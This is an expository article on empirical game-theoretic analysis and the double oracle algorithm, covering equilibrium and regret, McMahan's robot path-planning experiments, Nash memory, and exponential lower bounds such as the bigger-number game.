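# Double oracle and the step-by-step growth of strategy sets in empirical game-theoretic analysis

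## Games whose payoffs come from simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying strategic situations too complicated to write down as an exact mathematical game. An analyst runs a simulator of the situation under different combinations of strategies, records what each participant earns, and applies game theory to the resulting table of payoffs. The table covers only a few of the strategies the participants could use. The double oracle algorithm and its descendants are procedures for deciding which strategies to add.

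Many of the method's early cases were auctions. Suppose three programs bid in a series of three auctions, each for one good. They submit sealed bids, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the auctioneer announces the result before the next auction. Each bidder knows what the goods are worth to itself but has only probabilities for what they are worth to its rivals. A strategy must specify a bid for every combination of the bidder's possible valuations and the results it has seen so far. The rules are short, but the average profit of one strategy against two others is an expectation over all the valuations and all the ways the auctions could go. According to the survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025), mathematicians can work such auctions out by hand only in specially constructed cases. However, it is easy to simulate the series 10,000 times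 and average the profits.

The same difficulty arises outside economics. Kiekintveld (2008), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, gives the example of RoboCup, a competition in which teams of robots play football. The rules define the game completely, but the only way to learn how one team does against another is to play matches, and each match takes time.

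### Strategies, equilibrium and regret

The simplest mathematical description of a game, the normal form, consists of a set of players, a set Sᵢ of pure strategies for each player i, and a payoff function uᵢ for each player. A pure strategy is a complete plan for the whole game, so in the auction it is an entire bidding program and not a single bid. A profile s assigns one strategy to every player, and uᵢ(s) is what player i earns under it. For two players a payoff matrix can hold all of this. Here is the matrix for rock-paper-scissors, with the row player's payoffs:

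| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player earns the negative of each entry, so the payoffs always add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Players may also randomise. A mixture σᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's pure strategies, and its support is the set of strategies it plays with positive probability. The payoff uᵢ(σ) is player i's average payoff when every player draws a strategy from their own mixture in the profile σ. For example, if the opponent plays rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns ½ · 1 + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · (−1) = ¼, and scissors earns −¼.

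Paper is the best response to that mixture, meaning the strategy that earns a player the most while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Writing σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, a profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if every player is already playing a best response to the rest:

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every s′ᵢ in Sᵢ.

Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability ⅓. Every move then earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by changing. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, and many have several, with different payoffs.

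Two-player zero-sum games escape that last complication, because all of their equilibria give the same payoff. This number is the value of the game:

v = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

The first expression is the most that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent, and the second is the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. In a zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium mixture earns at least the value whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium mixtures do not provide this guarantee in games that are not zero-sum.

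For a profile that is not an equilibrium, regret measures how far off it is. Player i's regret is the most that player i could gain by deviating alone:

regretᵢ(σ) = max over s′ᵢ in Sᵢ of uᵢ(s′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ).

If no player's regret exceeds some small number ε, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game the sum of the two regrets is the exploitability. The two players' current payoffs cancel in that sum, which leaves

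exploitability(σ) = max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂) + max over s₂ of u₂(σ₁, s₂).

If both players use the rock-heavy mixture, each earns 0 on average and could earn ¼ by switching to paper. Each player's regret is therefore ¼, and the exploitability, which is the sum of the regrets, is ½. Some papers halve the sum, which gives ¼ here, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. Definitions of regret also vary. Wellman and colleagues define the regret of a whole profile as the largest of the players' regrets. Kiekintveld excludes a player's current strategy from the maximum over that player's strategies when the profile is pure, so some equilibria have negative regret.

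### Full, restricted and empirical games

An analyst who simulates an auction deals with three different games. The full game is the one of interest and includes every strategy the players could use. In the auction, the strategies are all possible functions from valuations and histories to bids, an infinite set.

The restricted game limits each player i to a chosen subset Xᵢ of their strategies in the full game, called the player's strategy set. Wellman and colleagues build a restricted game for the auction from one bidding rule. Before each round, the program calculates how much the next good would add to the value of the goods it has already won, ignoring later rounds, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. This fraction is the shading factor. Allowing only the factors 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gives each player three strategies. The payoffs in this game have exact values, though no one needs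 to know them.

The empirical game has the same strategies as the restricted game, but its payoffs are estimated from simulation. The survey contains a version of the auction small enough to calculate exactly, with two bidders, two goods and two shading factors. When both bidders use a factor of 0.3, each earns 5.68 in the restricted game and 5.50 in the empirical game, which is built from twenty simulated runs of each profile.

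The survey's term for the full game is the "base game", and many machine learning papers call the empirical game a "meta-game". The simulator is only a model of some real market or contest, so even a perfect solution of the full game can mislead if the simulator is poor.

### The inner and outer loops

Kiekintveld describes the method in four stages. The analyst picks candidate strategies, simulates them against each other, analyses the estimated game, and then refines the analysis by running more simulations or adding new candidates. These two refinements correspond to two nested loops.

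The inner loop keeps the strategy set fixed. It simulates profiles, averages the payoffs, and solves the resulting empirical game. For the three-bidder auction, 10,000 runs of each profile produced these average profits for one bidder, given the shading factors of its two rivals:

| Own factor | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
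| 0.5 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

Using 0.7 gives a bidder the lowest payoff in every column, so a rational bidder never uses it. Among the columns without 0.7, 0.3 always beats 0.5, though only by 0.1 (36.9 to 36.8) against two rivals at 0.5. The only equilibrium of this empirical game therefore has all three bidders at 0.3.

Confirming an equilibrium takes less simulation than finding one. To check that everyone bidding at 0.3 is stable, the analyst needs the payoffs for only three profiles: that one and the two in which one bidder switches to 0.5 or to 0.7. The full table for n players with m strategies each has mⁿ profiles. When the players are interchangeable, as they are here, only the number using each strategy matters, and the count falls to the binomial coefficient C(n + m − 1, n). Three bidders with three strategies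 then need ten profiles instead of 27. Five bidders with ten strategies each would still need 2,002, so the strategy set has to stay small.

The outer loop uses the solution of the current empirical game to search the full game for new strategies, adds them to the set, and returns the larger set to the inner loop. Because the search is not limited to strategies already in the empirical game, each round can add ones the analyst never thought of. Wellman and colleagues expect a set grown this way to cover the game better than a set of the same size fixed in advance.

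The inner loop of empirical game-theoretic analysis came first. Armantier, Florens and Richard (1998) restricted the players' strategy sets and computed equilibria from simulated payoffs in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models*, a working paper with a second version in 2000. The 2025 survey cites the 2000 version as the earliest known statement of the idea. In a 2001 dissertation, William Walsh used simulation to estimate payoffs for bidding strategies in a supply-chain game and looked for approximate equilibria among them. The next year, Walsh and a group at IBM published a study of pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three hand-written strategies. It was the first paper to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation. Wellman (2006), at the University of Michigan, named the approach in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, and a series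 of dissertations there then developed it. The word "empirical" distinguished it from the deductive style that dominated game theory at the time.

### What a hand-picked set leaves out

For years most studies used strategies that people had written or selected by hand. This is enough for some questions. In the Trading Agent Competition, a series of simulated markets in which research groups enter trading programs, the entrants form a natural strategy set, and an equilibrium among them is informative about that field of competitors. However, it may not be an equilibrium of the full game, where other strategies are available.

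Suppose an analyst models rock-paper-scissors but leaves out scissors. Paper beats rock and ties with itself, so the restricted game has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose paper and have zero regret. In the full game, either player could switch to scissors and win every time, so each player's regret is 1 and the exploitability is 2, the highest possible in this game. More simulation would not help, because the payoffs were already exact.

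If an equilibrium of the full game uses only strategies in the restricted set, it is also an equilibrium of the restricted game, because removing options cannot create a profitable deviation. But an equilibrium of the restricted game may not be an equilibrium of the full game, since a strategy outside the set could be a profitable deviation. In the auction, the winning factor of 0.3 was the lowest on offer, so a bidder might do better by shading further, to 0.2, but the table has no row for that. The survey does add a factor of 0.4, which earns 50.48 against two rivals at 0.3. Staying at 0.3 earns 51.5, so 0.4 is not a profitable deviation. Many other strategies, including programs that plan ahead for later rounds, would have to be tested before anyone could call this an equilibrium of the auction itself.

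Later work on trading games suggests that the worry matters in practice. In the continuous double auction, a market where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, researchers stopped designing strategies by hand and searched for them automatically, first with genetic algorithms and then with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. According to Wellman and colleagues, the strategies found this way outperformed the hand-written ones used in earlier studies.

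Armantier, Florens and Richard (2008), in *Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, show that enlarging the strategy set can lead to an equilibrium of the full game in the limit. They use a sequence of strategy sets, each containing the one before, that together come arbitrarily close to every strategy in the full game. If the full strategy space is compact (roughly, bounded and closed under limits) and average payoffs vary continuously with the strategies, then any sequence of equilibria of the restricted games has a subsequence that converges to an equilibrium of the full game. Their sets grow on a fixed schedule, for example as bidding functions built from more and more polynomial pieces. The theorem does not establish how good the equilibrium is at any particular stage, so they also compare each one with the best response from outside the set, which measures its regret in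 the full game.

Before the limit is reached, adding a strategy can increase regret, the most a player could gain by switching strategies. The survey reproduces an example that Patrick Jordan and colleagues devised in 2010, a symmetric two-player game with four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 respectively, whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2, 8 against strategy 3 and 4 against itself. If the analyst starts with strategy 1 alone, both players use it, and either could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. Adding strategy 2 moves the equilibrium to that strategy and raises the regret to 4. Adding strategy 3 moves the equilibrium again and raises the regret to 5. Adding strategy 4 reduces the regret to zero, because both players then use it in equilibrium. The analyst could have reached this equilibrium with only two strategies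 by adding strategy 4 straight after strategy 1.

The order in which strategies are added matters even more here because every addition requires more simulation. A fourth shading factor in the three-bidder auction doubles the number of distinct profiles, from ten to twenty. Given the current empirical game and a limited budget, the analyst has to decide which strategy to add next so that the solution soon has low regret in the full game. Jordan and colleagues named this the strategy exploration problem, and Wang, Ma and Wellman, in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, describe it as directing the growth of the model so that it becomes effective in as few rounds as possible.

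## How the double oracle algorithm works

The double oracle algorithm addresses the strategy exploration problem by solving the current restricted game, finding each player's best response in the full game to that solution, and adding both responses to the strategy sets. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) proposed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, seven years before Jordan and colleagues named the problem. McMahan and his coauthors were planning paths for robots and could calculate every payoff exactly, so their algorithm uses restricted games but no simulation.

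### A robot and a hidden sensor

Their robot has to cross a room to reach a goal. An adversary has put a sensor, such as a surveillance camera, somewhere in the room, and the robot cannot detect it. The robot has a map and knows the possible placements and the area a sensor would cover from each, but it does not know which placement the adversary chose.

McMahan and colleagues divided the room into a grid of cells. From each cell the robot can move in any of sixteen compass directions, and the cost of a move depends on its length. Cells the sensor covers add an extra cost, which falls from 20 next to the sensor to 10 at the limit of its range. Each sensor placement therefore determines a cost for every possible move, and the list of these costs is called a cost vector. If the robot knew the cost vector, it could find the lowest-cost path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast, standard shortest-path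 method.

Both the robot and the adversary do better by randomising, because an opponent could exploit a fixed path or placement. The problem is a zero-sum game in which the adversary's pure strategies are placements, the robot's are paths, and the robot's total cost is the adversary's payoff. In the notation used so far, the adversary is player 1, who maximises, and the robot is player 2, who minimises.

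One of their maps was of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, which they had filled with overturned tables and boxes for robot laser tag. The sensor could be in any of four locations and face any of eight directions, giving 32 placements. In equilibrium, the robot mixes among several paths, and the adversary puts almost all of its probability on four placements (0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11).

A linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, can solve this game directly, and good commercial software exists for such programs. However, this one needs a constraint for every move in every cell, which comes to 244,080 constraints on a grid of 135 by 113 cells with sixteen moves each. Dijkstra's algorithm is much faster, but it only works against a known cost vector.

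### One oracle

An average of cost vectors is also a cost vector. If the adversary uses one placement 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the expected cost of a move is 0.7 times its cost under the first plus 0.3 times its cost under the second. The robot's best response to this mixture is the shortest path under the averaged costs, so Dijkstra's algorithm can serve as a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes an opponent's mixture and returns a best response to it. Computer scientists call a subroutine an "oracle" when its inner workings do not matter to the algorithm that calls it.

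McMahan and colleagues first built an algorithm with an oracle for the robot alone. It includes every placement from the start but begins with no paths. Given some initial mixture q over placements, for example the uniform one, the oracle returns the robot's best path. A small linear program then finds the adversary's best mixture on the assumption that the robot can only use the paths found so far:

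maximise w, subject to Σₖ qₖ · cost(path j, placement k) ≥ w for every path j found so far,

where the probabilities qₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. This program has one such constraint per path, however fine the grid. The oracle finds the best path against the new mixture, the program gains a constraint, and the two steps alternate until the oracle returns a path that is already on the list.

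This is a case of Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method that splits a large linear program into a small "master" program and a subproblem. McMahan's (2006) doctoral thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, explains it with a graph. If there are only two placements, each path is a straight line on a plot of the robot's cost against the probability of the first placement. The robot always picks the lowest-cost path, so its cost follows the lowest line at each probability, forming a roof shape. The adversary wants the highest point of the roof.

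With only a few paths, the master program overestimates the lowest path cost at some probabilities. It finds the probability where this estimate peaks, and the oracle finds the path with the lowest cost there. Adding that path to the master program cuts off the peak. In McMahan's illustration, the estimate from three known paths peaks at a probability of 0.7, and the best response there is a fourth path that lowers the peak. The height of the peak is an upper bound on the value of the game, and it never rises as paths are added.

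The method's weakness is that it has to store a cost vector for every possible sensor placement. Suppose the adversary has two sensors and 100 possible locations. A cell that both sensors cover has no higher cost than a cell that one covers, so the adversary has to choose the two locations as a pair, and there are 4,950 pairs. On the finest grid in the experiments, storing 32 cost vectors took about 236 megabytes. At that rate, storing 4,950 would take more than 36 gigabytes, and the computer had half a gigabyte.

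### Two oracles

The double oracle algorithm has a best-response oracle for each player, and both strategy sets grow. It works for any finite two-player zero-sum game. Each set begins with one arbitrary strategy, and every round has four steps:

1. Solve the restricted game with strategy sets X₁ and X₂. Call the equilibrium mixtures σ₁ and σ₂.
2. Find b₁, player 1's best response to σ₂ among all strategies in the full game, and record U = u₁(b₁, σ₂).
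3. Find b₂, player 2's best response to σ₁ among all strategies in the full game, and record L = u₁(σ₁, b₂).
4. If U = L, stop and return σ₁ and σ₂. Otherwise, add b₁ to X₁ and b₂ to X₂ and start the next round.

U and L bound the value v of the full game. Player 1 cannot earn more than U against σ₂, and v is the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to, so v ≤ U. σ₁ guarantees player 1 at least L, and v is the most that player 1 can guarantee, so v ≥ L. Because player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's, the gap U − L equals the exploitability of the profile. It measures how far the current solution is from an equilibrium of the full game, and finding it requires no computation beyond the best responses that the algorithm already needs in each round. In practice, users stop when the gap falls below a chosen tolerance ε.

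The payoff in the restricted game is not itself a bound on v, because both players lack options and the restricted game can favour either of them. In the single-oracle version it was a bound, because only the robot lacked options.

U can rise and L can fall from one round to the next, so McMahan keeps the lowest U and the highest L found so far, along with the mixtures that produced them. These mixtures, which may come from different rounds, form a profile whose exploitability is the difference between the two saved bounds. The user can therefore stop the algorithm at any time and know how good the answer is.

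### An example with four strategies

Take a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which Rock beats Scissors by 2 instead of 1. A fourth strategy loses to Rock and Scissors by 1 and ties with Paper. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so if both players start with Rock their strategy sets stay the same throughout.

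In round 1 the only profile is Rock against Rock. Player 1's best response to Rock is Paper, which earns 1, so U = 1. Player 2's best response is also Paper, which holds player 1 to −1, so L = −1 and the gap is 2.

In round 2 each player has Rock and Paper, and both play Paper in equilibrium. Against Paper, Rock earns −1, Paper and the fourth strategy earn 0, and Scissors earns 1, so both players add Scissors. The bounds are again 1 and −1, so the gap is still 2.

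In round 3 each player has Rock, Paper and Scissors. None of the three is a best choice on its own, so all three must earn the same amount in equilibrium, which by symmetry is 0. If the opponent plays them with probabilities r, p and s, Paper earns r − s, so r = s, and Rock earns −p + 2s, so p = 2s. Since the probabilities add up to 1, r = ¼, p = ½ and s = ¼. Against this mixture the fourth strategy earns −¼ + 0 − ¼ = −½, so no strategy in the full game earns more than 0. Both bounds are therefore 0, and the algorithm stops.

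| Round | Strategies in each set | Equilibrium | U | L | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | (¼, ½, ¼) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth strategy never entered the restricted game, but the oracle still had to rule it out in each round, which in a table this small means reading off its payoff. The algorithm saves work when an oracle can find the best strategy without checking every one, as Dijkstra's algorithm finds a shortest path without checking every path.

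The second round did not reduce the gap, but it was useful because it produced Scissors. Rock had a probability of 0 in round 2 and ¼ in round 3, so an algorithm that discarded strategies as soon as they left the support would have had to find Rock again.

McMahan compares double oracle with fictitious play, an older algorithm that can use the same two oracles. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices, and in zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium. If both players start with Rock in the four-strategy game, their next three choices are all Paper, because the average still contains enough Rock to make Scissors a worse response. Scissors first does as well as Paper on the fifth choice, when the average is ¼ Rock and ¾ Paper. The double oracle algorithm finds Scissors in its second round, because solving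 the restricted game drops Rock at once, but it must solve a linear program every round.

### Why the result is an equilibrium

The proof by McMahan and colleagues assumes that each player has finitely many pure strategies, the payoffs are exact, the solution of the restricted game is an exact equilibrium, and both oracles return exact best responses in the full game.

The algorithm stops when a round adds no new strategy to either set. This must happen eventually because there are finitely many strategies. At worst, the sets grow until they contain every strategy, and the restricted game is then the full game.

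Now take a round that adds nothing, so that b₁ is already in X₁ and b₂ is already in X₂. The mixtures σ₁ and σ₂ are an equilibrium of the restricted game, and b₁ is one of the strategies in that game, so player 1 cannot gain by switching to it:

u₁(b₁, σ₂) ≤ u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

But b₁ is also a best response in the full game, so it earns at least as much as anything else player 1 could do, including σ₁:

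u₁(b₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

The two sides must therefore be equal, so U = u₁(σ₁, σ₂). The same argument for player 2 gives L = u₁(σ₁, σ₂). Since v lies between L and U, all three are equal. Player 1 has no strategy in the full game that earns more than v against σ₂, and player 2 has none that holds player 1 below v against σ₁. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so σ₁ and σ₂ are a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

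Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, give a shorter argument that the algorithm terminates, without using the bounds. If both players' best responses are already in their strategy sets, neither player can gain by deviating, so any round that has not reached an equilibrium must add at least one strategy. The algorithm therefore always terminates, but they construct games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game's description.

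Each premise can fail. Simulated payoffs are not exact, and a response found by machine learning may not be the best one. With infinitely many strategies, the sets could keep growing forever. For that case, *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that the algorithm still reaches an ε-equilibrium in finitely many rounds for any tolerance ε above zero.

### The 2003 experiments

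McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on the laser tag hall, divided into grids of different sizes and with different numbers of sensor placements. For comparison, they solved the full linear program directly with CPLEX, a commercial solver. The times are averages over five runs on a 1 GHz Pentium III:

| Grid | Placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
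| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

On the 135 by 113 grid with 92 placements, the direct method took almost two and a half hours and double oracle took 18.3 seconds, about 480 times faster. That ratio overstates the algorithm's advantage, because CPLEX was running low on memory in the three slowest cases and the double oracle times leave out some of the overhead of calling the solver. The two problems on the smallest grid are a fairer test, and double oracle was 30 and 12 times faster on them.

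Most of the speed came from Dijkstra's algorithm. When the adversary's mixture is fixed, the robot's problem is an ordinary shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves much faster than a general linear programming solver. The robot's oracle accounted for at least 90% of the total running time, and the small linear programs took a negligible share.

The algorithm also needed few strategies. With 328 placements it stopped after 47 rounds, so it used at most 48 of them, including the one it started with. With 32 placements, the number of rounds was nearly the same (15, 14 and 15) on grids of 2,430, 15,255 and 60,794 cells, although the number of possible paths grows enormously with the number of cells. McMahan and colleagues point out that some paths, such as those with loops, never need to enter the restricted game. If the algorithm added every strategy, it would be slower than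 solving the full game directly.

The double oracle algorithm was also faster than the single-oracle version on all seven problems, most clearly on those with many placements. Its second oracle was crude, computing the expected cost of every placement against the robot's mixture and taking the highest. But the restricted game contained fewer cost vectors, and handling those long vectors was a large part of the single-oracle version's work. All these figures come from one map. The researchers say their results on other maps were similar but do not report them.

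### Nash memory

Researchers in co-evolution reached a similar method from a different direction. Co-evolution is an evolutionary search in which each candidate's score depends on opponents that are also evolving. Such a search can cycle. In the four-strategy game, if each side responds only to the other's latest choice, play goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. The population can also lose a strategy that is useless now but needed later, as Rock was in round 2.

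To prevent this, Ficici and Pollack introduced "Nash memory" in 2003, the same year double oracle appeared. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, treats the two methods as parallel developments. Nash memory is a two-part archive. The first part holds the strategies in the support of the current equilibrium mixture, and the second holds strategies that have dropped out of it. When evolutionary search produces candidates that beat the mixture, a linear program finds a new equilibrium over these winners and both parts of the archive. In the example, Rock would move to the second part in round 2 and return to the first in round 3.

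Double oracle requires a best response, whereas Nash memory accepts any candidate that beats the current mixture, however it was found. Double oracle also keeps every old strategy, while Nash memory may discard some because the second part of its archive can have a size limit. The original Nash memory applied only to symmetric games, where both players can share one archive. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games in which the players have different strategies, such as the game between the robot and the adversary.

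The extended version of Nash memory is very close to double oracle. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a generalisation of double oracle to inexact responses. The paper also explains in what sense Nash memory improves "monotonically". In each round, a player's mixture is safe against a growing set of opposing strategies, those found so far, but its worst-case payoff in the full game need not improve. The example has the same pattern. In round 1 the only strategy found is Rock, which ties with itself. In round 2 the strategies found are Rock and Paper, and Paper loses to neither. In the full game, however, both have a worst-case payoff of −1, because Rock loses to Paper and Paper loses to Scissors.

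Their algorithm stops when the new responses no longer beat the current mixtures. With exact best responses, this rule is equivalent to testing whether U = L. With a weaker search, stopping shows only that the search found no better response, and they call the result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium.

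## When the algorithm stops and how long it can take

McMahan and colleagues proved that the double oracle algorithm always stops at an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. People who use the algorithm often say that it stops quickly, but they are describing the games they have tried. It is extremely slow in some games with very simple rules.

### What the proof guarantees

*CAP-DO* (2026), which applies double oracle to families of related games, uses the proof to limit the number of rounds. Every round except the last must add at least one strategy, so there can be at most one more round than there are strategies missing from the starting sets. If each player has N strategies and starts with one, 2(N − 1) strategies are missing.

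This guarantee is good for games given as payoff matrices, but few interesting games are given that way. A player who makes 20 yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ pure strategies, or about a million, and a player who makes 40 has about a trillion, though the rules of such a game might fit on a page. A number of rounds proportional to the number of strategies can therefore be exponential in the length of the rules. In the results below, "exponential" means exponential in that length.

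A weaker form of the guarantee holds when the oracles are slightly inaccurate. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that the algorithm reaches an ε-equilibrium if every response earns within ε of the best possible. When both oracles return strategies already in the sets, those strategies earn no more than the restricted equilibrium does, so a true best response could earn at most ε more.

### Evidence of speed in practice

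Zhang and Sandholm's theorems concern slow cases, but they report that double oracle and its descendants tend to need only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. They cite successes in Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game Stratego, and in the video game StarCraft. Nobody can compute an exact best response in games of that size, so the evidence there is how well the resulting programs play rather than a measured gap between U and L.

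The evidence is firmer where the oracles are exact. Double oracle took between 14 and 47 rounds on McMahan's path-planning problems. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) studies a vehicle that must cross a road network while an adversary with a limited budget disrupts some of the roads. Both players have exponentially many strategies. The vehicle's best response is a shortest path, and the adversary's is the solution to a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit). Double oracle solved problems of realistic size in seconds to a few minutes.

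Černý and colleagues also prove that finding an equilibrium of this game is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses a network with only one route, so the vehicle has no choice to make and the game reduces to the adversary's knapsack problem. The hardness therefore comes from a single call to the adversary's oracle, not from the number of rounds.

The algorithm may be fast because the strategy sets only need to grow as large as the equilibrium requires. *Online Double Oracle* tested this on random payoff matrices with a fixed number of columns and more and more rows, using a variant of the algorithm that adjusts its mixture a little at a time. The row player's strategy set grew at first and then levelled off at a size that depended on how many strategies the equilibrium used and hardly at all on how many the game contained. The paper gives no theorem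 for this result and describes bounding the size of the set as an important but challenging problem. Later convergence rates for online versions, such as the one in *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026), still take the final size of the set as given.

Random matrices are also a special case. In the next game, each player uses one strategy in equilibrium, but double oracle may add nearly all of the game's strategies.

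### The bigger-number game

Zhang and Sandholm's main example is a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Equal numbers score nothing. Otherwise the higher number wins 1 from the lower, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. With five numbers, the row player's payoffs are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
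| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The highest number never loses, so in the only equilibrium both players choose 4.

Suppose both players start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, which wins 2, while every larger number wins only 1. Both players add 1 to their sets. The equilibrium of that restricted game is for both to play 1, and the best response to 1 is 2. Each set keeps growing by one number per round, and the algorithm reaches the equilibrium of the full game only when both sets contain every number.

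Stopping early does not help, because in every round before the last each player could gain 2 by moving up one step. U is therefore 2, L is −2 and the gap is 4, the largest possible in this game, and the saved bounds do not improve until the last round. A random start is little better, since with probability ¼ both players start in the lower half of the numbers, and the algorithm then needs at least n/2 rounds.

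The rules stay short even when n is very large. The players choose their numbers in binary, one digit at a time from the left, without seeing each other's digits. To score the game, a referee only has to remember which of five situations the digits so far have produced: the players are level, either player is ahead by exactly one, or either player is ahead by more. The number of states therefore grows in proportion to the number of digits, k, while each player has 2ᵏ pure strategies. With 20 digits and a start at 0, the algorithm adds 1,048,575 strategies for each player before it finds an equilibrium in which each player uses only one strategy.

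A different choice of mixture would not speed this up. Let M be the highest number found so far, and take any mixture over numbers up to M. Any number above M + 1 earns exactly 1 against it, while the number one above the highest in the mixture's support earns more than 1. The oracle therefore never returns anything above M + 1. Fictitious play, which responds to the average of the opponent's past choices, is just as slow. Particular rules do badly in other games. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for every rule based only on restricted-game payoffs, there is a game in which the rule either fails or must add every strategy.

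### When an approximate answer comes sooner

Some exponential results are not as bad as this one. In guess-the-string, another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, player 1 picks a string of k binary digits and player 2 tries to guess it. Player 2 wins 1 if the guess is exactly right and loses 1 otherwise. Player 1 has to be completely unpredictable, so in the only equilibrium both players choose uniformly among all 2ᵏ strings. Any method that lists the strategies in an equilibrium must list all of them, so double oracle takes exponentially many rounds.

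An approximate equilibrium takes far fewer rounds than an exact one. Player 1 adds a new string, player 2 adds the same string in reply, and after about 2t rounds both have the same t strings and mix uniformly over them. Player 2 guesses correctly with probability 1/t, so player 1 earns 1 − 2/t on average. Player 1 could earn 1 by switching to a string outside the set, a gain of 2/t, while player 2 cannot gain by switching. Reducing player 1's possible gain to 0.01 therefore takes 200 strings and about 400 rounds, whether the strings have 20 digits or 40.

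The number of rounds needed for an error of ε is thus roughly proportional to 1/ε. Zhang and Sandholm consider this rate reasonable, so they find guess-the-string an unsatisfying counterexample. In the bigger-number game, even a rough approximation takes exponentially long, although the equilibrium has the smallest possible support.

### Ties and minimum gains

The algorithm does not specify which equilibrium to use when a restricted game has several, which best response to add when several tie, or which strategies to start with. Some of the exponential results hold only if these choices are the worst possible.

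In the bigger-number game, none of this matters after the start, because the bonus for being exactly one higher makes the restricted equilibrium and the best responses unique in every round. Without the bonus, every higher number is an equally good response, and an oracle might return the highest at once. Zhang and Sandholm's exponential result for this version assumes that the oracle always returns the lowest of the tied numbers. If a single oracle served both players and broke ties at random, it would need only about 14 steps on average to get from the lowest 20-digit number to the highest.

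They study the version without the bonus because it works even when players can see everything that has happened. The first digit at which the numbers differ decides the winner, so while the result is open, players know only that their digits have matched. With the bonus, players who could see how far ahead they were could use that information.

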